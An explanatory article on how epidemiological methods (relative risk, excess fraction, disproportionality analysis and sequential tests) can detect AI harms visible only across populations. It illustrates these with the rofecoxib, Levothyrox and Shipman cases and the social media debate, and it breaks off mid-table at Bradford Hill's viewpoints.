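# Detecting harms from AI systems that show up only across a population

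## How a harm can be invisible in every case and visible in the total

A *population-level harm* worsens outcomes across many people, though investigators may be unable to show that it affected any particular person. Smokers, for example, get lung cancer far more often than people who never smoked, but because both groups get the disease, a tumour alone does not prove that tobacco caused it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots, recommendation feeds and software that ranks job applicants, could cause harm in the same way. Some serve hundreds of millions of people, so a change too slight for any user to notice can add up to thousands of cases of harm.

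Much of the checking that AI systems receive consists of *individual-case checks*, which are reviews that judge one output, decision, conversation or incident on its own. For example, a moderator reads a flagged conversation, or an appeals officer reopens a refused loan. These checks work well when the harm is visible in the case itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of AI failures that held more than 750 incidents by 2024, each backed by at least one published report. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) drew on their work with the database to ask how a reporting system should handle a harm that emerges only in the aggregate, spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". One of their examples is an allegation that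 YouTube's recommendation algorithm showed election-fraud content disproportionately to users who already doubted the election. The complaint concerns a difference in proportions, and it is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed. They contrast this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down a government but had identifiable victims, families whom the authorities wrongly accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database includes both kinds of incident, though its editors find the aggregate kind among the hardest to analyse and compare. Their question was still open in 2026, when Rao, Keller and colleagues quoted it as a gap in current practice in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4.

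Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, has the longest experience with questions like this. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, describes the field as studying whether a population's exposure to a substance is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs. Most of this reasoning still applies if we replace the substance with an AI system and the disease with any bad outcome.

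### Counting against an expectation

*Exposure* here means contact with the AI system, either directly or through institutions and other people who use it. An applicant whose bank uses a model to score her is exposed even if she has never used the model herself. Researchers rarely have a good measure of exposure. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that health studies should routinely record AI exposure, as they already do diet and screen time. It proposes starting by asking people about their exposure, but cautions that people misjudge their own digital habits.

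The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurs without the technology, and the *denominator* is the number of people, uses or decisions among which harms are counted. A count of harms means little without a denominator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how much people use the systems, and how often a use does harm. If reports rise fourfold while use doubles and journalists become twice as likely to report each harm, the rate of harm per use has not changed.

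Suppose an outcome affects 10 in every 10,000 people a year, and an AI system raises the risk among its users by a fifth, to 12 in 10,000. The *relative risk* (RR), the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, is 1.2. One user's yearly risk rises from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. A family doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them users, would see an average of 2.4 cases a year instead of 2, and would have no reason to remark on the difference.

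Whether the difference is visible depends on how many people are counted. When rare events occur independently, their yearly number varies by chance with a standard deviation close to the square root of the expected number. The observed figures below are the averages that the raised risk would produce.

| Users | Cases expected without the system | Cases observed | Standard deviation from chance | Excess, in standard deviations |
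|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 12 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 120 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 31.6 | 6.3 |

With 10,000 users, the two extra cases are indistinguishable from chance, because a population with no added risk would produce 12 or more cases in about three years out of ten. With a million users, chance alone would produce an excess of 200 in fewer than one year in a billion. The effect on each person is the same, but the excess grows in proportion to the number of users while random variation grows only with its square root. A hundred times as many users therefore makes the excess ten times as large relative to the random variation. The excess equals (RR − 1) × √E standard deviations, where RR is the relative risk and E is the number of cases expected without added risk. A pilot study with 10,000 participants would be large by most standards, but it would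 very probably miss this harm.

An excess like the one in the bottom row is a *signal*, meaning that it warrants investigation but does not yet establish a cause. If the cases come in clusters, the noise is larger than the square root suggests. Checking the figures every month also raises the chance of a false alarm at some point, and statisticians developed sequential tests to account for this.

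An excess of 6.3 standard deviations rules out chance, but not other explanations. The expected figure of 1,000 cases assumes that users would have had the ordinary base rate without the system. Suppose that 5 percent of the population has a history of illness and a yearly risk of 48 in 10,000, while everyone else has a risk of 8 in 10,000. The overall rate is still 10 in 10,000. Now suppose that the system does no harm but appeals to people with such a history, who make up 10 percent of its users. The users' rate is then 12 in 10,000, and a million of them produce 1,200 cases. This is *confounding*, a distortion that arises when something else (here, the earlier illness) affects both exposure and outcome. A bigger sample doesn't remove it, and ten million users would only make the same false conclusion look more certain.

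The investigator needs the *counterfactual* rather than the general base rate. The counterfactual is what would have happened to these same people without the technology. *Attribution* means showing that the technology caused some or all of the observed change, and it always involves a comparison with this unobserved alternative. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, treats this as a missing data problem, since each person experiences only one of the two conditions and the outcome under the other is never observed. Researchers estimate the missing outcome from other people who closely resemble those exposed. Random assignment creates a comparable group by design, and the alternatives to it each have strengths and weaknesses. All of these methods have problems when one person's exposure changes another person's outcome, which is called *interference*. Höfler's example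 is influenza, where vaccinating some people also protects their neighbours.

### One sixth of the cases, but which sixth?

Grant that the investigators have dealt with confounding and that the 200 extra cases are a real effect. Their share of all cases among the exposed is the *excess fraction*. If R₁ is the risk with exposure and R₀ the risk without it, then

excess fraction = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1) / RR.

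With a relative risk of 1.2 this comes to 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, which agrees with the count: 200 out of 1,200.

Nobody can pick out the 200 extra cases from the 1,200 files, because the counts establish only how many cases there would have been without the system, and each file records what happened to one person under one condition. Höfler allows an exception where physical evidence ties the outcome to its cause, as when a bullet in a body matches a particular gun. The illnesses and losses that concern epidemiologists seldom leave such evidence, so an extra case usually looks like any other.

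We might at least hope to say that the system caused each case with a probability of one sixth. Lawyers call this figure the *probability of causation*, and they have often assumed that it equals the excess fraction. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, showed why that is a mistake. They divided the exposed people who fall ill within some period into those on whom the exposure had no effect, those who fell ill earlier because of it but would have done so within the period anyway, and those who would not have fallen ill during the period without it. The excess fraction includes only the last group, but the exposure also contributed to the illness of the second group, and a court may well want to count them.

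Greenland and Robins give the example of a group of soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test, who had 24 cases of leukaemia over 20 years where 18 were expected. The excess fraction is 6/24, or a quarter. Perhaps the radiation caused mutations in six men and had no effect on the others, in which case it contributed to a quarter of the cases. But perhaps it brought every leukaemia forward by five years. Six men who would have fallen ill after the study ended then fell ill before it ended, so the count is again 24 against 18, but the radiation contributed to every case. Both accounts fit the figures equally well, and Greenland and Robins note that a larger study would not help. Only knowledge of how the exposure works in the body could decide between them. They add a deliberately absurd case to show how much the excess fraction depends on the length of the study. Rabies killed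 practically everyone who developed it in the nineteenth century, but all its victims would have died within 120 years anyway, so over 120 years the excess fraction is zero.

There is a second gap if the exposure protects some people while it harms others. The AI system in the example might have prevented 300 of the 1,000 expected cases, say by sending people to a doctor in time, and caused 500 new ones. The total is still 1,200, but the system caused 500 of them, or five in twelve. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), showed that the excess fraction equals the probability of causation only if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone. If it sometimes does, the fraction is only a lower bound. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) describes the reverse case in medicine, a beneficial drug that makes the occasional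 allergic patient worse. The assumption that exposure never prevents harm would be hard to defend for a chatbot that comforts some lonely users and isolates others.

*Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) gives bounds on the probability of causation when there is no confounding. The lower bound is 1 − 1/RR. The upper bound is the proportion of unexposed people who escape the outcome divided by the risk among the exposed, or 1 if that quotient exceeds 1. In the example, the quotient is 0.999 divided by 0.0012, which is over 800, so the upper bound is 1. Even with a perfect count of a million users, the probability could be anywhere from one sixth to 1. A probability of 1 would mean that the system prevented all of the 1,000 cases due to occur and caused 1,200 others, which is hardly believable, but the counts do not rule it out.

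Even a precise figure would describe the average member of the group. To apply it to one claimant, an expert must assume that she resembles the population the data came from. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) calls this assumption exchangeability and illustrates it with a woman who developed diabetes after three years on a cholesterol drug. If she had other risk factors, or none, her own probability may be quite different from the average.

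In court, a claimant commonly has to show that causation is more likely than not. A relative risk above 2 meets this standard because it puts the lower bound on the probability of causation above one half, provided that the claimant is typical and the data are unconfounded. But a relative risk below 2 does not make causation improbable, as *The Probability of Causation* (2017) and *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, both stress. A relative risk of 1.2 therefore cannot settle a single user's claim in either direction. Greenland and Robins discuss a proposal by the American senator Orrin Hatch to pay every exposed case the attributable share of full compensation, instead of accepting or rejecting each claim outright. Each of the 1,200 would receive a sixth, and the total would equal full compensation for 200 people, without anyone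 having to identify them. If the system hastened many of the other cases, however, the scheme would pay too little.

### Four ways in which a harm hides

The simplest way for a harm to be visible only in the total is to slightly raise the rate of a common outcome. If an assistant that people use late at night raised the rate of insomnia among its million users from 10 to 10.5 percent, 5,000 more people would sleep badly, and each of them would look just like the 100,000 who already did. The extra cases are hard to notice because the outcome is already common. When an outcome is otherwise very rare, a handful of cases is enough to arouse suspicion, and such cases also make news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that databases compiled from news reports over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones.

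Harm can also lie in a difference between groups, even when each decision is defensible. A bank might refuse 30 percent of applicants from one district and 20 percent of equally solvent applicants from another, with an acceptable reason on file for every refusal. An auditor who reads the refusals one by one will find nothing wrong; she can detect the disparity only by comparing refusal rates for similar applicants. An overall average can also hide harm to a group. In the worked example, the 200 extra cases might all fall on 50,000 vulnerable users, whose risk would then be five times the normal one (250 cases where 50 were expected), while the other 950,000 faced no added risk. The relative risk for the whole population would still be only 1.2. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against this kind of averaging, and names adolescents attached to chatbots and people in crisis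 who turn to unregulated therapy bots as groups that may bear a disproportionate share of the harm.

Giving many people the same output can cause harm even when the output is good. A chatbot that suggests the same sound topic to each of 5,000 students looking for an essay subject has helped every student, but their teachers receive 5,000 essays on one theme. A reviewer would find no fault in any single output, so detecting the harm requires measuring how much the outputs differ from one another, compared with what the students would have written unaided. Repetition also matters when the output is wrong. Paeth and colleagues observe that even a small probability of a false answer can affect thousands of people when a system has millions of users. Mistakes that many people take from one source also don't cancel out in the total, as independent mistakes tend to.

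The last way is slow change in skills or habits. A clerk who lets an assistant draft all his letters may write a little worse unaided every year, though no single letter shows the decline. Because there is no incident to report and no date on which the harm began, somebody has to test the same people without the assistant over years. Records of use are easier to collect, and Rao and colleagues cite a suggestion that long-term tracking of how much and in what ways people use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may be necessary to identify "delayed and diffuse impacts". Such records would show how much the clerk used the assistant, but not whether his writing had got worse. The harm also becomes harder to measure as adoption spreads. Once nearly everybody uses a system, the few who do not are likely to be unusual in other ways, which makes them a poor guide to how the rest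 would have fared without it.

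## How statistical surveillance began in drug safety and hospitals, 1961 to the 2010s

Governments began to collect reports of drug injuries systematically after thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and that many women took for sickness in pregnancy. It damaged the embryo, and an estimated 10,000 babies were born with missing or severely shortened limbs or other defects. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently linked the injuries to the drug. McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5 percent of babies have some congenital abnormality, but that he was finding multiple severe ones in almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a rate at least 13 times as high. Such limb defects are so rare that most doctors never see one, so a few cases were enough to make a clinician look for a cause.

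Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was much harder to detect as a cause of harm. It raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, which were already common among the elderly arthritis patients who took it, so a doctor whose 74-year-old patient had a heart attack had no particular reason to suspect the drug.

### A drug that caused ordinary heart attacks

The first numerical warning came from VIGOR, a trial about stomach damage that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved the incidence of serious stomach and gut injuries, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a history of this class of drugs, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports a fivefold increase.

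VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show how the patients would have fared on neither drug. Its investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does, and *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that the 2000 publication attributed the difference to this effect. But if rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented four out of every five heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents. In 2002 an analysis that included unpublished VIGOR data from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, found a statistically significant increase in serious clotting events among rofecoxib users, but the drug stayed on the market for two more years.

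APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel, settled the matter. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* reports 1.5 heart attacks and strokes per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib against 0.78 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. The difference became significant only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. At these rates, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would see about one extra heart attack or stroke every three years. The excess fraction was 48 percent, so even with a randomised trial as evidence, an average claimant could not have shown from the relative risk alone that the drug had more likely than not caused her heart attack.

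Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, searched the records of British general practitioners to see whether the harm could have been found sooner. They took 3,218 rofecoxib users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure and matched them by age, sex, practice and date with 10,745 users who had not. Patients with a prescription in the previous three months had a risk 18 percent higher than patients who had stopped more than six months before. The researchers also used a case-crossover design, in which they compared each patient's rofecoxib use in the three months before the illness with the same patient's use in earlier three-month periods. This removes the influence of anything about the patient that stays constant, such as genes. With this design, they estimated the increase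 in risk at 83 percent.

They then repeated both analyses using only the data available at the end of each of the first five years after the drug's launch. The matched comparison gave a ratio of 1.48 after two years and 1.46 after three. The effect had hardly changed, but the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, had narrowed from 0.95–2.32 to 1.18–1.81 and no longer included 1. The case-crossover analysis produced a signal after two years, with a ratio of 3.94. That figure is probably too high, because prescribing of a new drug grows month by month, so patients are more likely to be on it in a later period than an earlier one whether or not it harms them. The researchers also knew which drug and which illness to look for, while a surveillance system would have been monitoring hundreds of drug-illness pairs. Three years looks like a safer estimate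 than two of the time needed to detect the effect, and it would still have been well before the drug's withdrawal.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues also cite an estimate that rofecoxib caused about 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes. It multiplies the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients found in APPROVe by the more than 80 million people who took the drug, which assumes that they all took it for as long as the trial's participants did. In the British data, more than half of the current users in the comparison group had been taking it continuously for three months or less, and the researchers found no clear increase in risk for such short use. The true total is therefore likely to be lower, though nobody can determine it by going through patients' files.

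### Counting reports without counting patients

During these years regulators relied mainly on *spontaneous reporting*, which is surveillance that depends on people to report suspected harms. AI incident databases work much the same way. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 in response to thalidomide. *Pharmacovigilance in perspective* describes how health workers and patients now send reports to the regulator by post, telephone or internet. France has required doctors to report since 1984 and pharmacists since 1995, according to *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance*, and has accepted reports directly from patients since 2011.

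These schemes suit injuries like those caused by thalidomide, because someone has to suspect the drug before they can report it. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious adverse reactions go unreported, and they say spontaneous reporting is poor at detecting some events, including common illnesses such as heart disease. A reporting database also doesn't show how many people took the drug, so twenty reports of liver failure could come from 20,000 users or from two million.

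Analysts try to get around this with *disproportionality analysis*, which compares the reports about one drug with the reports about other drugs. If liver failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, the drug may be causing it. The analyst sorts every report in the database into a two-by-two table, shown here with invented numbers.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | Total |
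|---|---|---|---|
| The drug of interest | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

There are two common measures, which *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, an analysis of reports about a cancer treatment, defines as follows:

proportional reporting ratio (PRR) = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

reporting odds ratio (ROR) = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc

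In the example, liver failure makes up 2 percent of the reports about the drug and 0.5 percent of the reports about all other drugs, so the PRR is 4.0. The ROR is (20 × 99,500) / (980 × 500), or 4.06. The two are close because liver failure is a small share of both sets of reports.

Chance can produce a high ratio when a is small. To allow for this, the analyst calculates the standard error of the logarithm of the ROR, √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), which is 0.23 here and depends almost entirely on the 20 reports in the first cell. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ROR is 2.6 to 6.4. *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate* applies a commonly used rule that counts a PRR as a signal if it is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic, a measure of how far the table departs from chance, is at least 4. The example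 easily meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared of about 43.

The PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. The ratio also shifts when people change what they report. Suppose that a television programme about the drug prompts 1,500 patients to report tiredness. The drug now has 2,500 reports, and the 20 cases of liver failure make up 0.8 percent of them. The PRR falls from 4.0 to 1.6 and the signal disappears, although the drug's risk to the liver has not changed.

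### A surge of reports in France

In March 2017 the German company Merck, which is separate from the American company of the same name, changed the inactive ingredients of Levothyrox, a thyroid hormone that millions of French people took every day, replacing lactose with mannitol and citric acid. The French medicines agency, ANSM, opened an investigation the same month to watch for disturbances of hormone levels (ANSM, 2018). The change attracted heavy media coverage in August (Roche, Robert and Salam, 2022, *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks*), and patients began submitting large numbers of reports through a web portal that the health ministry had set up that year.

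*Comparison of Safety Profiles of the New and Old Formulations of Levothyroxine*, whose authors include employees of the manufacturer, counted 295 reports for the old formula and 42,775 for the new one over periods of similar length. The raw count rose 145-fold, while reports confirmed by a health professional rose 37-fold, from 149 to 5,503. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, French patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, 42 percent of all those collected that year, and most of these reports concerned the new formula. At the regional centre in Nice, staff reviewed 1,544 patient notifications for 2017, of which 1,372 were about Levothyrox.

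The number of patients was known in this case, because French health insurance records show who received the drug. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported 14,633 notifications by mid-September among 2,528,847 people who had received at least one reimbursement for the new formula, or 0.58 percent. After analysing cases up to the end of November, the agency estimated that 0.75 percent of 2.3 million patients had reported an adverse effect, and it later raised the figure to 1.43 percent. But these percentages measure only how many people reported symptoms, most often tiredness, headache, insomnia, dizziness, muscle and joint pain and hair loss. If one patient in ten had felt unusually tired during those months for any reason, 230,000 people could have reported it, about 13 times the number of cases the agency had analysed by then. To interpret the reports, investigators needed to know how common the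 symptoms were before the change and how readily patients reported them. Patients had plainly become readier to report. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien noted that the agency itself suggested the portal had amplified reporting, and the agency later judged that under-reporting was much less of a problem than usual.

ANSM found no new kinds of effect and no change in severity among 12,248 cases from the autumn, 90 percent of which came from patients. This was some reassurance, but the mix of symptoms could not show whether they had become more common. The mix would stay the same if a new formula made every side effect of the old one ten times as common, or if publicity multiplied every kind of report by ten. Disproportionality analysis cannot distinguish the two for the same reason. The fall in reports from October 2017 was also consistent with both explanations. ANSM linked it to the arrival of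 alternative products, which would have ended the exposure of patients who switched, but interest in the story might also have faded.

Better evidence came from records that did not depend on anyone deciding to report. *Consequences of switching to the new Levothyrox formula in France* (2019), by public-health researchers at EPI-PHARE, used the French national database of reimbursements and hospital stays to compare patients in 2017 with patients in 2016. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the hospitalisation rate was 5 percent lower in 2017, the death rate was about the same, and sick leave was 2 percent higher, though sick leave rose by a similar amount among people who took a different kind of medicine. Patients made an average of 6.20 outpatient visits in 2017, up from 6.08 in 2016. EPI-PHARE found that the extra visits were only to GPs and hormone specialists, and only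 in August, September and October, the months of the media coverage.

This is good evidence against a large increase in serious illness. It is weaker evidence about the complaints patients actually made, because tiredness or hair loss often isn't recorded in a reimbursement database. The researchers did look for a rise in prescriptions for symptoms such as pain, dizziness and migraine, and found none. Still, publicity may not be the whole explanation. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes a 2011 change in the composition of another brand of the same hormone. Israeli doctors began to hear of problems, mostly hormonal imbalance, before they knew the formula had changed. Similar changes in Denmark and New Zealand had led to hundreds of reports. A minority of French patients may therefore have reacted to the new tablets, but we can't tell how many from the count of reports.

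### Murders that passed as natural deaths

Harold Shipman, a GP near Manchester, killed patients, most of them elderly women, with injections of diamorphine (medical heroin) for more than twenty years. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes one victim, an 81-year-old it calls Laura Macey. One day in January 1986 she had a bad chest and was expecting a visit from him, and that afternoon her family found her dead on the sofa. Sixteen years later, a public inquiry concluded that he must have killed her and counted her as the 65th of 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Shipman could sign the death certificates himself, and nobody was surprised when an old woman with a chest complaint died.

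Unlike the extra heart attacks among rofecoxib users, these deaths could in principle have been traced individually, because a post-mortem could have found the drug, but nobody had grounds to order one. The government asked Professor Richard Baker to review Shipman's practice. He compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or in his surgery with the number expected from the pattern among other local GPs. By 1998 the excess among patients aged 65 or over was 175 women and 49 men. Spiegelhalter and Best point out that this almost exactly matched the number of victims in that age group whom the inquiry later confirmed from individual evidence.

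Richard Baker counted the deaths among Harold Shipman's patients only after Shipman's arrest. In 2003, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues asked how early a statistician monitoring the figures all along could have raised the alarm. Repeated checks with an ordinary test would eventually flag even an innocent doctor, so they used a *sequential test*, which controls the false-alarm rate as data arrive. Statisticians had developed such methods during the Second World War to check the output of armaments factories.

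Let E be the number of deaths expected among a doctor's patients so far and O the number observed. The test compares two hypotheses, that patients are dying at the expected rate and that they are dying at R times that rate. If deaths occur independently, the second hypothesis makes the observed count R^O × e^(−E(R − 1)) times as probable as the first does. Taking the logarithm gives the running score:

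log-likelihood ratio = O ln(R) − E(R − 1)

In a test for a doubling of mortality, R is 2 and the score is 0.693 × O − E. Each actual death adds 0.693, and each expected death subtracts 1. On average, the score falls by about 0.31 per expected death for a doctor with ordinary mortality and rises by about 0.39 for one whose patients die at twice the normal rate.

The alarm sounds when the score passes ln[(1 − β)/α]. Lauritzen (2004) explains in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that α is the probability of wrongly accusing an ordinary doctor and β the probability of wrongly clearing one whose patients die at R times the expected rate. With both set at 1 percent, the threshold is ln(99), or 4.6. *Severe head injury in children*, a comparison of intensive care in England and Wales, used the same limit. The false-alarm rate stays under control however often anyone checks the score, because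 for an ordinary doctor the likelihood ratio averages 1 at every stage, and a ratio with that property has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99.

If a GP's patients are expected to have four deaths a year at home but have eight, then after three years E is 12 and O is 24. The score is 16.6 − 12 = 4.6, just enough for an alarm, and by then 12 more patients have died than expected. If α and β are one in a million, the threshold is a stricter 13.8, and the same GP would reach it after nine years and 36 extra deaths.

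Shipman killed so many patients that the choice of threshold hardly mattered. The score for his older female patients would have passed even the one-in-a-million threshold in 1985. Spiegelhalter and Best describe him as theoretically detectable at the end of that year, just before Mrs Macey's death and 13 years before his arrest. By then he had killed 64 people, and he would kill nearly 200 more. But nobody had compiled the figures the test needed on deaths among each doctor's patients.

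### Innocent doctors above the threshold

England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs. If a health authority had tested them all with α at 1 percent, it could have expected up to 270 false alarms from chance alone. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but this works only if chance is the main reason doctors differ.

The inquiry commissioned Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London to find out whether monitoring was practical. Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) reported that they linked deaths between 1993 and 1999 in the national register to the lists of patients registered at each practice. Mortality varied more than 30-fold between GPs even after adjustment for patients' ages. Some doctors look after nursing homes or specialise in caring for dying people, and the records contained very little that would identify those doctors.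 Frail patients were therefore concentrated on certain doctors' lists, which is the confounding described in the previous section. To allow for differences between patients that it could not measure, the team widened the range of variation that counted as normal.

It also used a version of the test called a *cumulative sum chart* (CUSUM), which resets the score to zero whenever it would go negative. Without the reset, a doctor's score could fall so far over twenty good years that it would take years of excess deaths to bring it back to zero. The drawback is that every chart will cross the threshold if monitoring lasts long enough, so the designer can only choose how long that usually takes.

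At one threshold, the method flagged 12 of the 1,009 GPs in the study, including Shipman. An investigation of the other 11 found that many of their patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the figures. A more sensitive threshold flagged 33 GPs. The news report *Shipman repeat* gives the method a detection rate of 97 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If other areas resembled the study's, nearly 300 innocent GPs across England and Wales would have faced questions and a comparison with Shipman at the stricter threshold, and over 850 at the more sensitive one.

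Spiegelhalter and Best concluded that such charts were feasible for GP practices if the data were good, but only as a screening tool, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages. They also noted that patients were about to register with practices instead of individual doctors, which would make one doctor's excess deaths harder to detect. If one of five partners with similar lists doubles the death rate among his own patients, the rate for the whole practice rises by only a fifth. The line on a chart designed to detect a doubling would then tend to drift downwards, as it does for a doctor whose patients die at the normal rate.

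Hospitals were more promising, because surgical records describe how ill each patient was before the operation. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a risk-adjusted sequential test to 23,020 heart-bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007, to find hospitals where the odds of dying within 30 days were at least double what the patients' condition predicted. In 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports identified five cases of high mortality at two hospitals. The two methods agreed quite closely, but the state's classification was also a statistical judgement and could not show whether any of these hospitals gave poor care.

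### Searching whole populations

*Active surveillance* searches the records of a defined population for excess harms, so it does not need anyone to suspect a cause. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up an early example, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, in 1990 with several large health-care organisations. Each organisation's records, linked by a common identifier, show who its members are, which vaccines they received and when, and what they were later diagnosed with in its clinics and hospitals. From the mid-2000s, the project's researchers could update their data every week and compare the number of illnesses in the days after vaccination with the number expected.

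Vaccine researchers had no obvious value of R to put into the sequential test. A new vaccine might multiply the risk of some illness by ten or raise it by a quarter, and a test tuned to one possibility can do badly on another. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues solved this with the *maximised sequential probability ratio test* (MaxSPRT), which at every look uses the value of R that best fits the data. That value is simply O/E, provided that it is above 1. Substituting it into the earlier formula gives

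maximised log-likelihood ratio = O ln(O/E) − (O − E),

and the score is zero when O does not exceed E.

The gain is greatest for small increases in common outcomes. In the earlier example of an AI system with a million users, there were 1,200 cases where 1,000 were expected. A sequential test for a doubling gives 1,200 × 0.693 − 1,000, or −168, and would long since have ended with a finding of no harm. The maximised test gives 18.8, which is overwhelming evidence of an excess. However, because it uses whichever R gives the strongest evidence of harm in the observed data, it needs a higher threshold than a test with a single fixed R to keep the same false-alarm rate. To calculate that threshold, the analyst has to decide in advance how long the surveillance will last.

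In 2008 the Datalink's weekly monitoring detected an excess of fever-related seizures in one-year-olds who had received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection at the same visit, the combined vaccine roughly doubled the risk of a seizure in the second week after vaccination, adding about one seizure per 2,300 doses. Such seizures are common at that age, so a paediatrician who saw one would have had little reason to blame the choice of vaccine. The children given separate injections were a close approximation to the counterfactual, since they had received the same protection at the same age.

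The FDA's Sentinel system extended the approach to medicines. In 2007, after the withdrawal of rofecoxib, Congress required the agency to build a system that could search the records of 100 million people by 2012. A pilot, Mini-Sentinel, began in 2009, and the full system followed in 2016. Participating insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same program to run, and they return mainly summary counts. For each person, Sentinel needs the dates of insurance coverage, the drugs that pharmacies dispensed, and the diagnoses on medical claims. The insurance dates supply the denominator, because without them someone who had changed insurers would appear to have stayed healthy.

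Both systems depend on the accuracy of E, as did the monitoring of GPs. Suppose researchers take the expected number from older records, made when doctors diagnosed the illness slightly less often, and get 900 when the true figure is 1,000. Even if the product is harmless, about 1,000 cases will occur, and the maximised score will be 5.4, high enough to raise an alarm at the usual 5 percent error rate. In a larger population, a smaller percentage error in E can cause a false alarm.

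Exposure has to be recorded as well. For a vaccine, the record gives the product, the date and the child's name. A pharmacy claim is almost as good, though it shows only that the patient collected the pills. But someone who buys a painkiller over the counter leaves no claim, so the system counts her as unexposed. If a drug doubles a risk and a third of the people counted as unexposed are taking it, that group's rate is a third higher than it should be, and the relative risk appears to be 1.5 instead of 2. This problem became more serious when researchers applied the same methods to medical algorithms, because a patient's file often does not record whether an algorithm was used in her care.

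## Social media and the dispute over cause, 2012 to 2026

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin note in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018. Social media spread over much the same period. The share of American adults using it rose from 5 percent in 2005 to 79 percent in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022). Ordinary surveys were enough to reveal the rise in depression, but the dispute is over how much of it, if any, the platforms and their recommendation algorithms caused.

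The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame social media for a large part of the rise in teenage depression. They date the start of the rise to about 2012, when smartphones were becoming common among American teenagers. Depression rose far more among the young than among older adults. It also rose more among girls than among boys, and girls use image-based platforms such as Instagram more heavily. Girls who spend many hours a day on social media report more depression than girls who spend few. Britain, Canada and Australia had similar rises at about the same time, which makes a purely American explanation unlikely. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that phones caused harm by displacing sleep, play and time with friends for a whole generation, including children who would rather have stayed off them.

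Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in a *Nature* review of the book that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects this large and had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. She argued that studies following the same teenagers over time tend to find that those who are already unhappy later use the platforms more, or differently. She points to older causes of distress, such as poverty, violence and discrimination. Sceptics also suspect that teenagers have become more willing to admit to distress and doctors more willing to screen for it, much as French patients became more willing to report symptoms after the Levothyrox publicity. Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, has focused on the survey data and finds the associations too small to support the alarm.

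### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

Epidemiologists have a standard list of questions for disputes over cause. Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician whose research with Richard Doll had linked smoking to lung cancer, set it out in *The environment and disease* (1965).

| Viewpoint | Question |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the outcome among the exposed? |
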